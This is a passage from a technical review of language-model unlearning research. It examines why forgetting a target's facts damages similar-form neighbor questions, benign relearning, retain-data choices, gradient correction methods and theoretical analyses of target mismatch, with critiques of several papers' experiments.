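A same-form question often asks for the same attribute as the forget question it copies. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same wording as the Rowling question and also asks for a birth date. Unlearning might have damaged the model's response to that wording, or its recall of birth dates however the question is worded. The comparison in the table can't separate these explanations, because the linked and same-domain sets differ from the forget set in wording and often in attribute too.

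In a paraphrase check, GPT-4o reworded the neighbor questions, and the researchers kept those with three paraphrases that the original model could answer. The same-form group still lost more than the others, 56% against 49% under gradient ascent and 58% against 49% under NPO, with smaller gaps for the two refusal methods. Chang and Lee take this as confirmation that syntactic similarity matters beyond surface wording. But a paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the requested fact the same, so damage that persists after paraphrasing seems to fit the attribute explanation better.

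The paraphrase gap is also fragile. After gradient ascent, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.310 and 0.313. Their relative drops differ because the same-form group started at 0.70 and the other at 0.62. Gradient ascent may simply have lowered all the answers to a common level.

The researchers also ran gradient ascent on one set of same-form questions and tracked the Frobenius norm of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) on other questions. The norm rose faster for questions of the same form than for questions of a different form. The gradient of $-\log p$ tends to grow as the model's probability $p$ for the answer falls, so the faster rise may only reflect that the same-form answers were becoming less likely. To show that forgetting one question pushes the weights in a direction that harms another, the researchers would have needed to compare the directions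 of the two gradients.

### Companies lose more than people

Chang and Lee also tested whether similarity of subject causes the damage. They divided same-form questions into those about people, companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. All the targets were people, so if subject were the cause, scores should have fallen most on questions about people. Gradient ascent instead lowered the score by 51% for people and by 79% to 84% for the other four categories. They conclude that subject is secondary and that the result further supports the importance of form.

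The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, since the result is hard to reconcile with a simple theory in which damage is greatest for things of the same type as the target. The result doesn't support the second half, because Chang and Lee chose all five categories to have the same form as the forget questions. A difference in form therefore can't explain why companies lose more than people, at least not one that their measure detects.

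One possible explanation is that the model knew the non-human facts less well to begin with. Those categories started at 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.77 for people, and weakly learned facts may be easier to erase. Another is the question templates. They come from questions about people, and "When was {X} born?" makes no sense for a company, so the non-human questions must use a different mix of templates or modified ones. Questions in different categories could then differ in difficulty and in the attribute they ask for.

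The numbers also have problems. Gradient ascent and NPO have identical scores to three decimals in all four non-human categories, although their scores for people differ. DPO's score for people after unlearning is listed as 0.721, which is also its forgetting score. The main results instead give 0.135 for the same-form set, whose other scores match those for people exactly. If 0.135 is right, DPO lowered the score for people by 82% and the scores for the other categories by 75% to 84%, so people and the other categories were affected about equally.

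A cleaner experiment would vary form, attribute and subject separately. For example, it could ask for birth dates in the wording of the forget questions and in very different wording, ask for other attributes in nearly the same wording, and do all of this for novelists and non-novelists whose facts the model knew equally well. *SUITE*, the benchmark by Peleg and colleagues, does part of this by including separate questions that share only a form or only a word with the target. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's, that the model loses more on questions that resemble the forget questions in both wording and content than on questions about related people.

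### Relearning from harmless sentences

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) study the reverse process, relearning, in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text can bring back the forgotten facts even if the text doesn't contain them, an effect called benign relearning. Earlier work had attributed it to shared topic, which would mean that a model made to forget Harry Potter recovers most from other text about Harry Potter.

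The researchers compared topic and form on TOFU, after making Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors. They tried to recover the authors' full names, using questions such as one that asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956. The same-topic fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, and the same-form set asked for the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the target questions, measured with the edit-distance formula on whole sentences, was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

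After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same-form set recovered the forgotten names within a few steps, while fine-tuning on the same-topic set recovered none even after many. The same-form set also recovered more after NPO and after a third method, SCRUB. This is surprising because the same-topic questions contain the forgotten names. The model was fine-tuned on "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" and still could not give that name when asked for it. Training it to name other authors was enough to recover the forgotten names, which suggests that unlearning had mostly suppressed answering such questions and left the names in place.

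Yoon and colleagues also reran the earlier benchmark behind the topic explanation. Its sets of more relevant text were larger, so one pass through them gave a model more updates. When the number of steps was equal, the advantage of relevant text mostly disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about the books.

They report that in the unlearned model, same-form sentences are much closer to the target sentences than same-topic ones are, both in the model's internal representations and in the direction of the weight updates they produce. Chang and Lee's norm check did not compare directions. If a training step on one author's name moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on another's, recovery will spread to sentences of the same form, and damage should too when the step is reversed. However, the study measures recovery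 rather than over-forgetting, and it has the same confound, because the same-form set shares both an attribute and a sentence pattern with the target questions.

Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions into varied structures before unlearning. They report that this suppressed relearning, made the model forget faster and reduced the damage to its other abilities. The remedy doesn't depend on whether wording or attribute is to blame, since it only requires avoiding a forget set of hundreds of questions built on a few patterns.

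### Training on each kind of neighbor

If same-form neighbors lose the most, it makes sense to include them in the retain set. Chang and Lee tested this by training on each of the three sets in turn and testing on all three. In one series they used ordinary training on the retain questions, and in another they penalized departures from the original model's predictions on those questions. The table shows the relative drop averaged over the four unlearning methods, calculated from the scores they report for each method.

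| Retain training | Linked | Same-domain | Same-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary, on linked | 50.2% | 50.1% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary, on same-domain | 57.3% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary, on same-form | 53.7% | 50.2% | 46.8% |
| Matching predictions, on linked | 59.6% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Matching predictions, on same-domain | 59.4% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Matching predictions, on same-form | 53.8% | 53.7% | 58.3% |

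On same-form questions, training on the same-form set beat the average of the linked and same-domain sets by 14.7 points with ordinary training and by 7.35 points when the model was trained to match its old predictions. With matching, the same-form set also gave the best results on linked and same-domain questions. With ordinary training, the linked set did better on linked questions, and the two sets tied on same-domain questions.

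The advantage of same-form training averaged 14.7 points but varied widely by method. It was 35 points for gradient ascent, 15 for refusal training and 11 for DPO, while NPO did 2 points worse with same-form training than with the other sets. These figures give a developer who uses NPO little reason to prefer same-form questions, at least with ordinary retain training.

The paper doesn't mention holding back some questions of each kind for testing. If the researchers trained and tested on the same questions, part of same-form training's advantage on same-form questions comes from memorization. Memorization can't explain why same-form training also helped the other two sets in the matching series, so that result is more persuasive. Choosing better retain data reduced the damage, but even the best combination in the table lost 47% of its same-form score.

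If questions of the same form revive forgotten names after unlearning, as the relearning study suggests, then training on them during unlearning may leave some of the target's facts recoverable. Li and colleagues had a similar concern when they chose Wikitext over biology text as retain data for WMDP. Chang and Lee kept the forgetting scores comparable, but they calculated them on the forget questions and didn't report how well the model answered other questions about the target.

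### Pairing each target with its own neighbors

Developers also have to decide how to combine retain examples with forget examples during training. Bushipaka et al. tested this on 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, using 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions. Of the retain questions, 364 were about linked neighbors, 1,144 about people of the same profession and 293 about general knowledge. Their linked neighbors include places as well as people, and they object to the mutual-link rule because it leaves some of these neighbors out. For example, the historian Benedetto Varchi's page links to Florence, his birthplace, but the Florence page doesn't link back.

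They compared three ways of pairing the questions, each over four passes of training on Llama 3.1 8B:

- One-to-one sampling uses only as many retain questions as there are forget questions, so 98 per pass.
- Cyclic sampling goes through all 1,801 retain questions and repeats the forget questions as often as necessary, so a question about Varchi may share a training step with a neighbor of someone else.
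- Modular sampling also uses the whole pool, but pairs each target's forget questions only with that target's own neighbors. It pairs the general questions at random.

With one-to-one sampling, the model barely forgot anything in four passes, and Bushipaka et al. call the practice inefficient. But the model saw each forget question only four times, compared with about 74 times under cyclic sampling. When they ran one-to-one sampling for 100 passes with DPO, it reached a forgetting score of 0.79 and a utility score of 0.78, above the original model's utility of 0.73. The weak forgetting seems to come from too little training rather than from the one-to-one ratio.

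The comparison between cyclic and modular sampling is fairer because both use the whole pool. With DPO, modular sampling improved forgetting by 12% and left utility unchanged. With NPO, it made little difference. With gradient difference, forgetting was around 0.9 for most of the people and utility was higher across targets. The researchers suspect that related pairs give a steadier training signal, but acknowledge they can't explain the result.

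Bushipaka et al. also varied the neighbors while keeping cyclic sampling. Training on linked neighbors led to more forgetting with gradient difference and NPO, but training on same-profession neighbors consistently kept utility higher. The same-profession set was more than twice the size of the linked set, counting the general questions in both, and the test set contained further same-profession questions from the same source. Either could explain the higher utility. The abstract recommends a diverse mix of neighbors, but a balanced mix of the two kinds did no better on forgetting or utility, so this experiment doesn't support the recommendation. Bushipaka et al. did not have a separate same-form set to compare.

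### Anchors from a knowledge graph

*GONE* picks neighbors from a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact, such as "Einstein, won, Nobel Prize". For every fact to forget, its method takes the nearby facts in the graph and selects the ten most similar in meaning. These serve as anchors, which the model keeps training on while it forgets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n \left[-\log p(y_n \mid x_n)\right]$$

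The first term is the NPO loss on the target fact. The sum runs over the anchors, where $x_n$ and $y_n$ are an anchor's question and answer and $w_n$ is its weight. The researchers measure preservation on other facts about the same subject that belong to a different family of relations and whose answers are more than three links away from the target's answer. For example, if the target fact is an award, they might test whether the model still knows the subject's place of birth.

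On Mistral-7B, the anchored method removed the target facts completely and scored 0.839 on preservation, while NPO forgot almost as much and scored 0.717. On Llama-3-8B, the anchored method forgot far more than NPO (1.000 against 0.635) but preserved less (0.698 against 0.938). The two methods forgot such different amounts that these preservation scores are hard to compare. NPO's preservation score was also higher than the original Llama's 0.728, so the score must partly reflect learned habits of answering rather than preserved knowledge.

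To see whether similarity predicts damage, the researchers ranked the facts they wanted to keep by the cosine similarity of their representations to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.85 for the least similar quarter of the kept facts and 0.75 for the most similar quarter. The researchers attribute the gap to collateral drift near the forgotten facts.

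The paper doesn't report the probabilities in each quarter before unlearning, so the similar facts may have been harder all along. The quarter averages are also puzzling because the paper reports that the probability over all retained facts fell from 0.916 before unlearning to 0.852 afterward. If both results come from the same run, the two middle quarters must average about 0.90, higher than the least similar quarter, and damage would not rise steadily with similarity.

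### Replacing neighbors with random facts

Another experiment tested how much the choice of anchors matters by replacing a share of them with random entities at least six links away in the graph and repeating the unlearning on Llama-3-8B.

| Anchors replaced | Preservation | Target facts forgotten | Multi-step questions forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.882 | 0.062 | 0.223 |
| 30% | 0.908 | 0.071 | 0.199 |
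| 50% | 0.901 | 0.065 | 0.223 |
| 80% | 0.894 | 0.088 | 0.355 |

Preservation was slightly higher with 80% random anchors (0.894) than with none (0.882). *GONE* presents this as a sign that the method tolerates badly chosen neighbors. Taken at face value, the result would mean that choosing neighbors carefully makes no difference, which would undercut the idea of anchoring and conflict with Chang and Lee.

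But the models in this test had hardly unlearned anything. With clean anchors, the forgetting score for target facts was 0.062, close to the original model's 0.074 without any unlearning and far below the 1.000 the same method scored in the main experiment. A model that has forgotten nothing will preserve the target's neighbors no matter which anchors it trained on, so the test can't show whether the choice of anchors matters when a model does forget its target.

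The preservation test is also poorly suited to detecting the effect of nearby anchors. Good anchors should help most with facts close to the target, but the researchers excluded those facts from the test. Random anchors from far away in the graph could protect the tested facts just as well. The result could still be consistent with the claim about form, because replacing a related company with a random one may not change the wording of a question about its headquarters.

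The method's results on RWKU point the other way. The neighbor score fell from 90.7 to 57.7 while the target score fell from 79.6 to 50.9, so neighbors lost 1.15 points for each point the target lost. With NPO trained using the same kind of added weights, neighbors lost 0.40 points per target point. The researchers attribute the damage to entanglement between the neighbors and the target. However, the retain data they describe for this run came from RWKU's tests of general ability, such as reasoning and truthfulness, rather than from the targets' neighborhoods. The lack of neighbors in the retain data may explain the damage, since general instructions alone also protected linked neighbors poorly in *Opt-Out*. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody repeated the RWKU run with real neighbors in the retain data.

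### Giving nearby examples more weight

*What Should LLMs Forget*, a paper dated October 2026, measures how close each retain example is to the forget set inside the model and samples the closest ones more often, which avoids having to decide which kind of neighbor matters. This adaptive neighborhood sampling is one part of a larger reinforcement learning method that rewards the model for refusing forget questions and answering retain questions.

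The distance from an example to the forget set is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x - \mu_f)^{\top}\, \Sigma_f^{-1}\, (h_x - \mu_f)}$$

where $h_x$ is the model's representation of the example and $\mu_f$ and $\Sigma_f$ are the mean and covariance of the forget-set representations. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation for less if it lies in a direction where the forget examples themselves vary a lot. The researchers chose it over ordinary and cosine distance because it separated forget examples from retain examples best. They then rank the retain examples from nearest to farthest and assign each the weight

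$$w(x) = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil \alpha N \rceil}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of retain examples, $\alpha$ is the share of them that gets extra weight and $\beta$ sets how much. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 2$. The nearest example then has a weight of almost 3, the hundredth has a weight of 2, and everything from the two-hundredth onward has a weight of 1. The model still sees distant examples, only less often.

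The ranking is calculated once, before reinforcement learning starts. Training could make it outdated by changing the representations, but on a subset of RWKU the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 across training steps.

On RWKU with Llama-3-8B, adding the weighted sampling to the rest of the method raised the neighbor score from 61.6 to 67.7 with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, GRPO. Forgetting barely changed, with the target score (lower is better) going from 24.0 to 23.7 with PPO and from 22.1 to 22.6 with GRPO. The original model's neighbor score was 87.6, so the sampling recovered about a quarter of the drop caused by the rest of the method. With GRPO, the final neighbor score was still slightly below the 71.9 of the baseline the researchers were trying to improve, although the model forgot much more of the target.

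This is better evidence than *GONE*'s replacement test that the choice of retain examples matters, because the models had clearly forgotten most of the target and the researchers tested them on its neighbors. It doesn't show whether form or subject makes a neighbor vulnerable. Distance between a model's internal representations can reflect both, and Yoon and colleagues' finding that same-form sentences lie close together there suggests that the weighting would favor many same-form questions without anyone writing templates for them. Looking at which examples get the highest weights could test this.

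## Why similar facts are lost together: the mathematics

On RWKU, extra retain training on the examples closest to the forget set reduced the damage to neighbors, which suggests that it is related to closeness inside the model. A short calculation makes this connection precise and shows why making a model forget Rowling's birthday in every wording tends to make it forget some facts about Emma Watson too.

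### What one step does to another question

Let $L_q(\theta) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid q)$ be the model's loss on question $q$ when its weights are $\theta$. The gradient $g_q$ is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast that loss rises as the weight increases. One step of gradient ascent on a target question $f$ moves the weights to $\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_f$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on any other question changes by about

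$$L_q(\theta') - L_q(\theta) \approx \langle g_q,\, \theta' - \theta \rangle = \eta\, \langle g_f, g_q \rangle = \eta\, \|g_f\|\, \|g_q\| \cos(g_f, g_q)$$

The inner product $\langle g_f, g_q \rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. Forgetting $f$ makes the answer to $q$ less likely when this sum is positive, has no effect on it when the sum is zero, and makes it more likely when the sum is negative.

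The formula applies in the same way to a reworded question about Rowling and a question about Watson. The developer wants a large inner product for the first and zero for the second. If the inner product is larger for the Watson question, changing the step size can't help, because every step damages the model's answer to that question more than its answer to the reworded one.

Chang and Lee tracked gradient norms, which are only one factor in this product. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tracked the inner products. Starting with a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, they ran gradient ascent on five facts per author. After 60 steps, ROUGE-L on those facts had fallen from 0.99 to 0.42. It had fallen to 0.63 on the other five facts about the same authors, and to 0.64 on facts about other authors. Likewise, the gradient of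 a forgotten fact overlapped with the gradients of other facts about its author no more than with those of facts about other authors.

Sharing a subject therefore did not increase the damage in this experiment. However, the fictional authors in TOFU have similar biographies, so many retained questions resemble the forgotten ones in wording and attribute. This resemblance may have raised the damage to facts about other authors to the level seen for facts about the same author.

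Kim and colleagues also found that a forget set does more harm when it contains facts the model never learned. They compared three automatic ways of building a forget set for TOFU:

| Forget set | Share of facts the model never learned | Cosine of their gradient with the retain gradient | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs from free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| Texts built as in RWKU | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
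| Their own method | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The retain loss rises with the cosine, as the formula predicts, but the share of unlearned facts also rises with the cosine and could explain part of the trend. Kim and colleagues explain that when the model has no memory of a fact, there is nothing specific for the gradient to erase, and it overlaps broadly with everything else.

### A toy case

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has three weights and four questions have these gradients, each about one unit long:

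- the target question, $(1, 0, 0)$;
- a neighbor's question, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$;
- rewording A of the target question, $(0.9, 0.3, 0.32)$;
- rewording B of the target question, $(0.9, -0.3, 0.32)$.

With $\eta = 1$, a step along the target's gradient raises the loss by 1 on the target, by 0.9 on each of the two rewordings, and by 0.6 on the neighbor.

To spare the neighbor, the developer can subtract the part of the step that points in the neighbor's direction. The overlap is 0.6, so that part is $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.36, 0.48, 0)$, which leaves a step of $(0.64, -0.48, 0)$. The table also shows the effect of lengthening this new step until the target loses as much as before.

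| Question | Plain step | Neighbor's direction removed | Same step, lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Neighbor | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewording A | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.675 |
| Rewording B | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.125 |

When the target loses the same amount with and without protection, protecting the neighbor reduces forgetting only for rewording A, which leans toward the neighbor in the second coordinate. Rewording B leans away from the neighbor and loses more than it did without protection. A question that identifies Rowling through the films Watson acted in might behave like A, and one that identifies her by her birthplace might behave like B. If so, even complete protection of Watson would leave most wordings open to forgetting, and the developer would mainly have to check the ones that mention Watson.

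The corrected step quickly loses its effect on the target as the gradients become more similar. For gradients of length 1 whose cosine is $c$, it moves the target by $1 - c^2$, which is 0.64 at a cosine of 0.6 but 0.02 at 0.99. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured cosines of 0.990 and 0.999 between forget and retain gradients in two small image classifiers at an early stage of training, and attributes the damage from unlearning to this similarity. At 0.99 the developer would have to make the step 50 times longer to compensate, and the small-step approximation would probably no longer hold.

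### Correcting the forgetting gradient

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, apply this correction to language models. Their method, gradient rectified unlearning, looks for the step closest to the original one that doesn't raise the retain loss to first order. For gradient ascent, the solution is

$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{\max(\langle g_f, g_r \rangle,\, 0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\; g_r$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient of the retain loss. If the two gradients don't conflict, the step stays as it was. Otherwise the method removes the harmful part, as in the toy case. A small batch of retain data gives a noisy estimate of $g_r$, so the method keeps a running average over recent batches, and it also caps the length of the corrected step. *MAAT* (2026) uses the same conditional rule.

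Wang and colleagues added the correction to five unlearning methods and reported better forgetting and utility with all five on TOFU. Their forgetting score compares the unlearned model's answers with a retrained model's, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no detectable difference. When gradient ascent removed 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, the correction raised this score from −16.9 to −3.5.

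The correction improved both measures, even though the toy case suggests that sparing the neighbors should weaken forgetting somewhat. Gradient ascent alone had reduced the model's utility to zero, and a collapsed model answers very differently from a retrained one, so preventing the collapse would by itself bring the model's answers closer to those of a retrained one. On WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, the correction did sometimes weaken forgetting, by amounts that Wang and colleagues consider negligible.

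The correction protects retained questions only on average, which can hide damage to a particular neighbor. Suppose the retain batch in the toy case holds the neighbor and one unrelated question with gradient $(0, 1, 0)$. Their average gradient is $(0.3, 0.9, 0)$, and the corrected step is $(0.9, -0.3, 0)$. The average loss doesn't change, but the neighbor still loses 0.3 while the unrelated question gains 0.3. A retain set made mostly of unrelated questions would protect neighbors even less. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) describes stricter methods that keep the step at right angles to the gradient of every retained example. These methods protect each example in the sample, but each added constraint removes another direction in which the model could forget.

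The correction has two further difficulties. First, the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the actual step is no longer exactly the corrected one. Second, retain gradients vanish when a model already fits the retained data perfectly. If the model answers a question with probability 0.999, the loss gradient is almost zero, so the correction does nothing to protect the answer, even though a large step could still destroy it. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates* mentions a method that avoids this by using the gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss.

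### Why one step doesn't describe a whole run

Gradients change as the weights do. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed the inner products at every step while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU by gradient ascent. The inner products on the forget set started near zero and reached a magnitude of about 350,000. Those on retained data changed in a similar way, and most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40 of about 60.

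The growth comes from the logarithm in the loss. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so a token whose probability has fallen to 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers the model has already forgotten, and even a slight overlap with other questions seriously damages the model's answers to them. NPO's shrinking factor, described earlier, counteracts this. Wang, Zhou and colleagues propose a more direct fix, weighting each token by a power of its probability.

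Kim and colleagues' run had the same slow start. The retained facts still scored 0.97 after 12 steps but 0.71 after 36. A developer who measured the damage after a few steps would have badly underestimated it, so Kim and colleagues present the formula as a diagnostic for a single step. It predicts the sign of each effect and which questions will be damaged more, but not the final loss.

### Damage relative to a retrained model

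The one-step formula describes how the unlearned model differs from the original. Dolgova and Stich derived how the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, in settings simple enough to solve exactly.

They begin with linear regression, in which the model predicts a number by multiplying a list of features $x$ by its weights. The training data contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After fitting all the data, the model takes $T$ steps of gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$. For a retained example $x_q$, the expected squared error exceeds the retrained model's by

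$$\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2 \; c\, \sigma^2 + (\text{terms that shrink as the data set grows}), \qquad c = \left(\frac{(1 + 2\eta \|x_f\|^2)^T - 1}{\|x_f\|^2}\right)^2$$

In the proof, each unlearning step multiplies the error on the deleted example by $1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$ and shifts the prediction for $x_q$ by $2\eta\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ times the current error on the deleted example. The shifts add up to a total proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle$, and squaring the error squares that factor.

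If their features have the same length, a neighbor with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted example therefore has nine times the excess loss of one with a cosine of 0.3. The ratio is nine, rather than the three that the one-step formula seems to imply, because the one-step change nearly cancels on average. For squared error, the gradient is twice the error times the features, so the one-step change is proportional to the product of the errors on the two examples. Those errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so this term lowers the neighbor's loss about as often as it raises it. The remaining term is the square of the shift, which always raises the loss.

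The constant $c$ grows quickly with the number of steps. With features of length 1 and $\eta = 0.05$, ten steps give the near neighbor an excess loss of about $2.1\sigma^2$ and the far neighbor $0.23\sigma^2$. After twenty steps, these losses are $26.6\sigma^2$ and $3.0\sigma^2$. The ratio is still about nine, but the far neighbor's excess loss is now higher than the near neighbor's was after ten steps. In this model, stopping early protects distant knowledge more effectively than anything that changes only the ratio.

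### Random labels

Another way to unlearn is to train the model on random labels for the deleted examples. Dolgova and Stich analyze this for logistic regression with two classes, where the model computes a score $z = \langle \theta, x \rangle$ and turns it into a probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. They assume more features than examples, so the original and retrained models both fit the retained data exactly.

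Every update in this procedure is a weighted sum of the deleted examples' features. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little, the weights can move only within the space that the deleted examples span. A retained example changes only through its projection onto that space:

$$\langle \theta_T, x_q \rangle - \langle \theta_{\text{retrained}}, x_q \rangle = \alpha_q^{\top}\left(z_T^{F} - z_0^{F}\right)$$

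Here $z_0^F$ and $z_T^F$ are the scores of the deleted examples before and after unlearning, and $\alpha_q$ holds the coordinates of the projection of $x_q$. This version leaves out weight decay.

Suppose the toy vectors are features, with a deleted example at $(1, 0, 0)$ and a retained neighbor at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The neighbor's coordinate along the deleted example's direction is 0.6, so if training on random labels lowers the deleted example's score from 4 to 0, the neighbor's score falls by $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$. A neighbor that started with a score of 3, a probability of 95%, ends with a score of 0.6, a probability of 65%.

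With several deleted examples, a neighbor can lie entirely in the space they span without being very close to any one of them. For example, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, but deleting both of those vectors leaves no part of it protected. If something similar holds for language models, a forget set with hundreds of varied questions exposes more neighbors than we would expect from each neighbor's distance to the nearest forget question.

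### Why retain training doesn't reach new questions

The obvious remedy is to train on the retained data during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich prove that if the model trains on all of it for long enough, with vanishing weight decay, its expected scores on every retained training example return to the retrained model's. This is not guaranteed for new examples.

For example, suppose the retained example is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ with a score of 3, and the deleted one is $(1, 0, 0)$. Dolgova and Stich take the retrained model to be the one with the smallest weights that fit the retained data, which here are $(1.8, 2.4, 0)$. This model gives the deleted example a score of 1.8 because it resembles the retained one. Random labels force that score to 0 instead. The weights $(0, 3.75, 0)$ give the deleted example a score of 0 and still give the retained example a score of exactly 3.

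Neither model has seen the new example at $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$. The retrained model gives it a score of 2.4, a probability of 92%, and the unlearned model gives it 1.05, a probability of 74%. In general, the gap between the scores equals the retrained model's score for the part of the new example that only the deleted examples account for. More training on the same retained example would not close this gap, because the unlearned model already fits that example perfectly.

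For language models, this suggests that a model can regain its accuracy on every neighbor question in its retain set and still do worse on other questions about the same people. A neighbor score that includes questions from retain training would not show the damage.

### Better targets for the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich call this problem target mismatch. Training on random labels makes the model guess on the deleted examples, while a retrained model would make an informed prediction. This difference carries over to similar examples. In the calculation above, the damage would disappear if unlearning trained the deleted example toward 1.8 instead of 0.

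Nobody knows the retrained model's predictions without retraining, so they propose an approximation called Local Teacher Distillation. In the main experiment, the network to be changed was a ResNet-56 image classifier and the target was half of CIFAR-100's couch pictures. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the average representation of the deleted pictures and select the 1,000 retained pictures most similar to it.
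2. Train a much smaller network, the teacher, on those 1,000 pictures with their true labels. It never sees the deleted ones.
3. Train the original network on the retained pictures with their true labels and on the deleted pictures with the teacher's predicted probabilities.

The table gives accuracy on couches, averaged over five runs. The last column is the mean distance from the retrained network across the three kinds of couch pictures.

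| Method | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% | 24.3 |
| Random labels | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% | 12.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% | 4.9 |

The distilled network came closest to retraining overall, and distillation took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining. However, the random-label network did better on new couches, where, in theory, better targets should help most. The results for both methods varied by about six points between runs, so this may be noise. The random-label network also kept more of what it had learned from the deleted pictures, which would help it recognize new ones.

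The results depended heavily on which pictures the teacher was trained on. A teacher trained on the nearest pictures recognized 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost exactly the retrained network's rate. Teachers trained on random or distant pictures recognized almost none of them, and the networks they taught ended up recognizing 20.0% and 15.9% of them, respectively. The method also depends on having a fairly uniform forget set, such as half of one class. For a more varied set, Dolgova and Stich suggest clustering the deleted examples and possibly training a teacher for each cluster.

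### What changes in a language model

Several assumptions behind these results fail for language models:

- **Fixed features.** In regression, an example's features never change, whereas unlearning a language model changes its internal representations too. The drift may be small, since *What Should LLMs Forget* found the ranking of retain examples by distance almost constant during its training, but that was one method on part of RWKU.
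- **One vector per example.** Answering a question involves many tokens and layers, and each adds to the gradient. No single representation determines how much two questions overlap.
- **An exact fit to the retained data.** This is nearly true of facts from a recent fine-tuning run, as in TOFU, but a model doesn't reproduce most of its pretraining text exactly.
- **Independent noise and one deleted example.** The squared law relies on both. Facts about Rowling recur in thousands of documents, so the model's errors on them aren't independent, and removing a few hundred questions is far from removing one isolated point.

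*What Should LLMs Forget* and Su and colleagues both report that retained material closer to the forget set was damaged more, which matches the qualitative prediction. Both measured damage against the original model, though, so part of the effect could be cross-influence that retraining without the forget set would also produce. Neither tested whether damage grows with the square of the similarity.

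Target mismatch has a close counterpart in language models. *UIPE* uses overlapping gradients to make a model forget more, but it doesn't address what the model should answer afterward. *What Should LLMs Forget* addresses this by using questions about invented people as a stand-in for a retrained model. The original model spreads its probability over more answers when the person is invented, so the method trains it to do the same at the words that carry a forgotten fact. This probably approximates retraining better than a fixed refusal does. But a model trained without any text about Rowling would still assign high probability to a year after "born in", and training that only rewards a flatter distribution doesn't preserve this pattern.

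The paper's experiments on RWKU are consistent with this concern. Before the extra sampling of near neighbors, adding the flattening lowered the target score from 25.6 to 22.1 and the neighbor score from 70.4 to 65.3 with GRPO. With PPO, the target score fell from 27.7 to 24.0 and the neighbor score from 63.9 to 61.6. Stronger forgetting of any kind might have lowered the neighbor score as much, so a fair test would compare flattened and more realistic targets at the same level of forgetting.

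## Experiments that make a model's knowledge less entangled

Most of the evidence that similar knowledge disappears together comes from comparing different texts or questions within one model. Su and colleagues found that models lost more knowledge of passages closer to the forget set. But these passages also tend to differ from distant ones in other ways. They may repeat the forget set's phrasing, the original model may have learned them less thoroughly, and it may have learned part of what it knows about them from the deleted data. Any of these differences could cause the loss instead of similarity.

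A cleaner test keeps the forget set, the retained text and the unlearning method the same and changes only how the model stores knowledge. If over-forgetting then decreases, the cause must be how the model stores knowledge.

### The 2024 entanglement score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced a measure of entanglement that later studies reuse. It compares the spread within the forget and retain sets with the gap between them:

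$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{average of } \|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 \text{ over the retain set} + \text{average of } \|\phi_j - \mu_F\|^2 \text{ over the forget set}}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_F - \mu\|^2\right)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of an example, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the average representations of the retained and forget sets, and $\mu$ is the average over both sets. Suppose each representation is a single number, with retained examples at −1 and 1 and forget examples at 3 and 5. The score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget examples move to 0 and 2, so that they overlap the retained ones, the score rises to 2/0.25 = 8.

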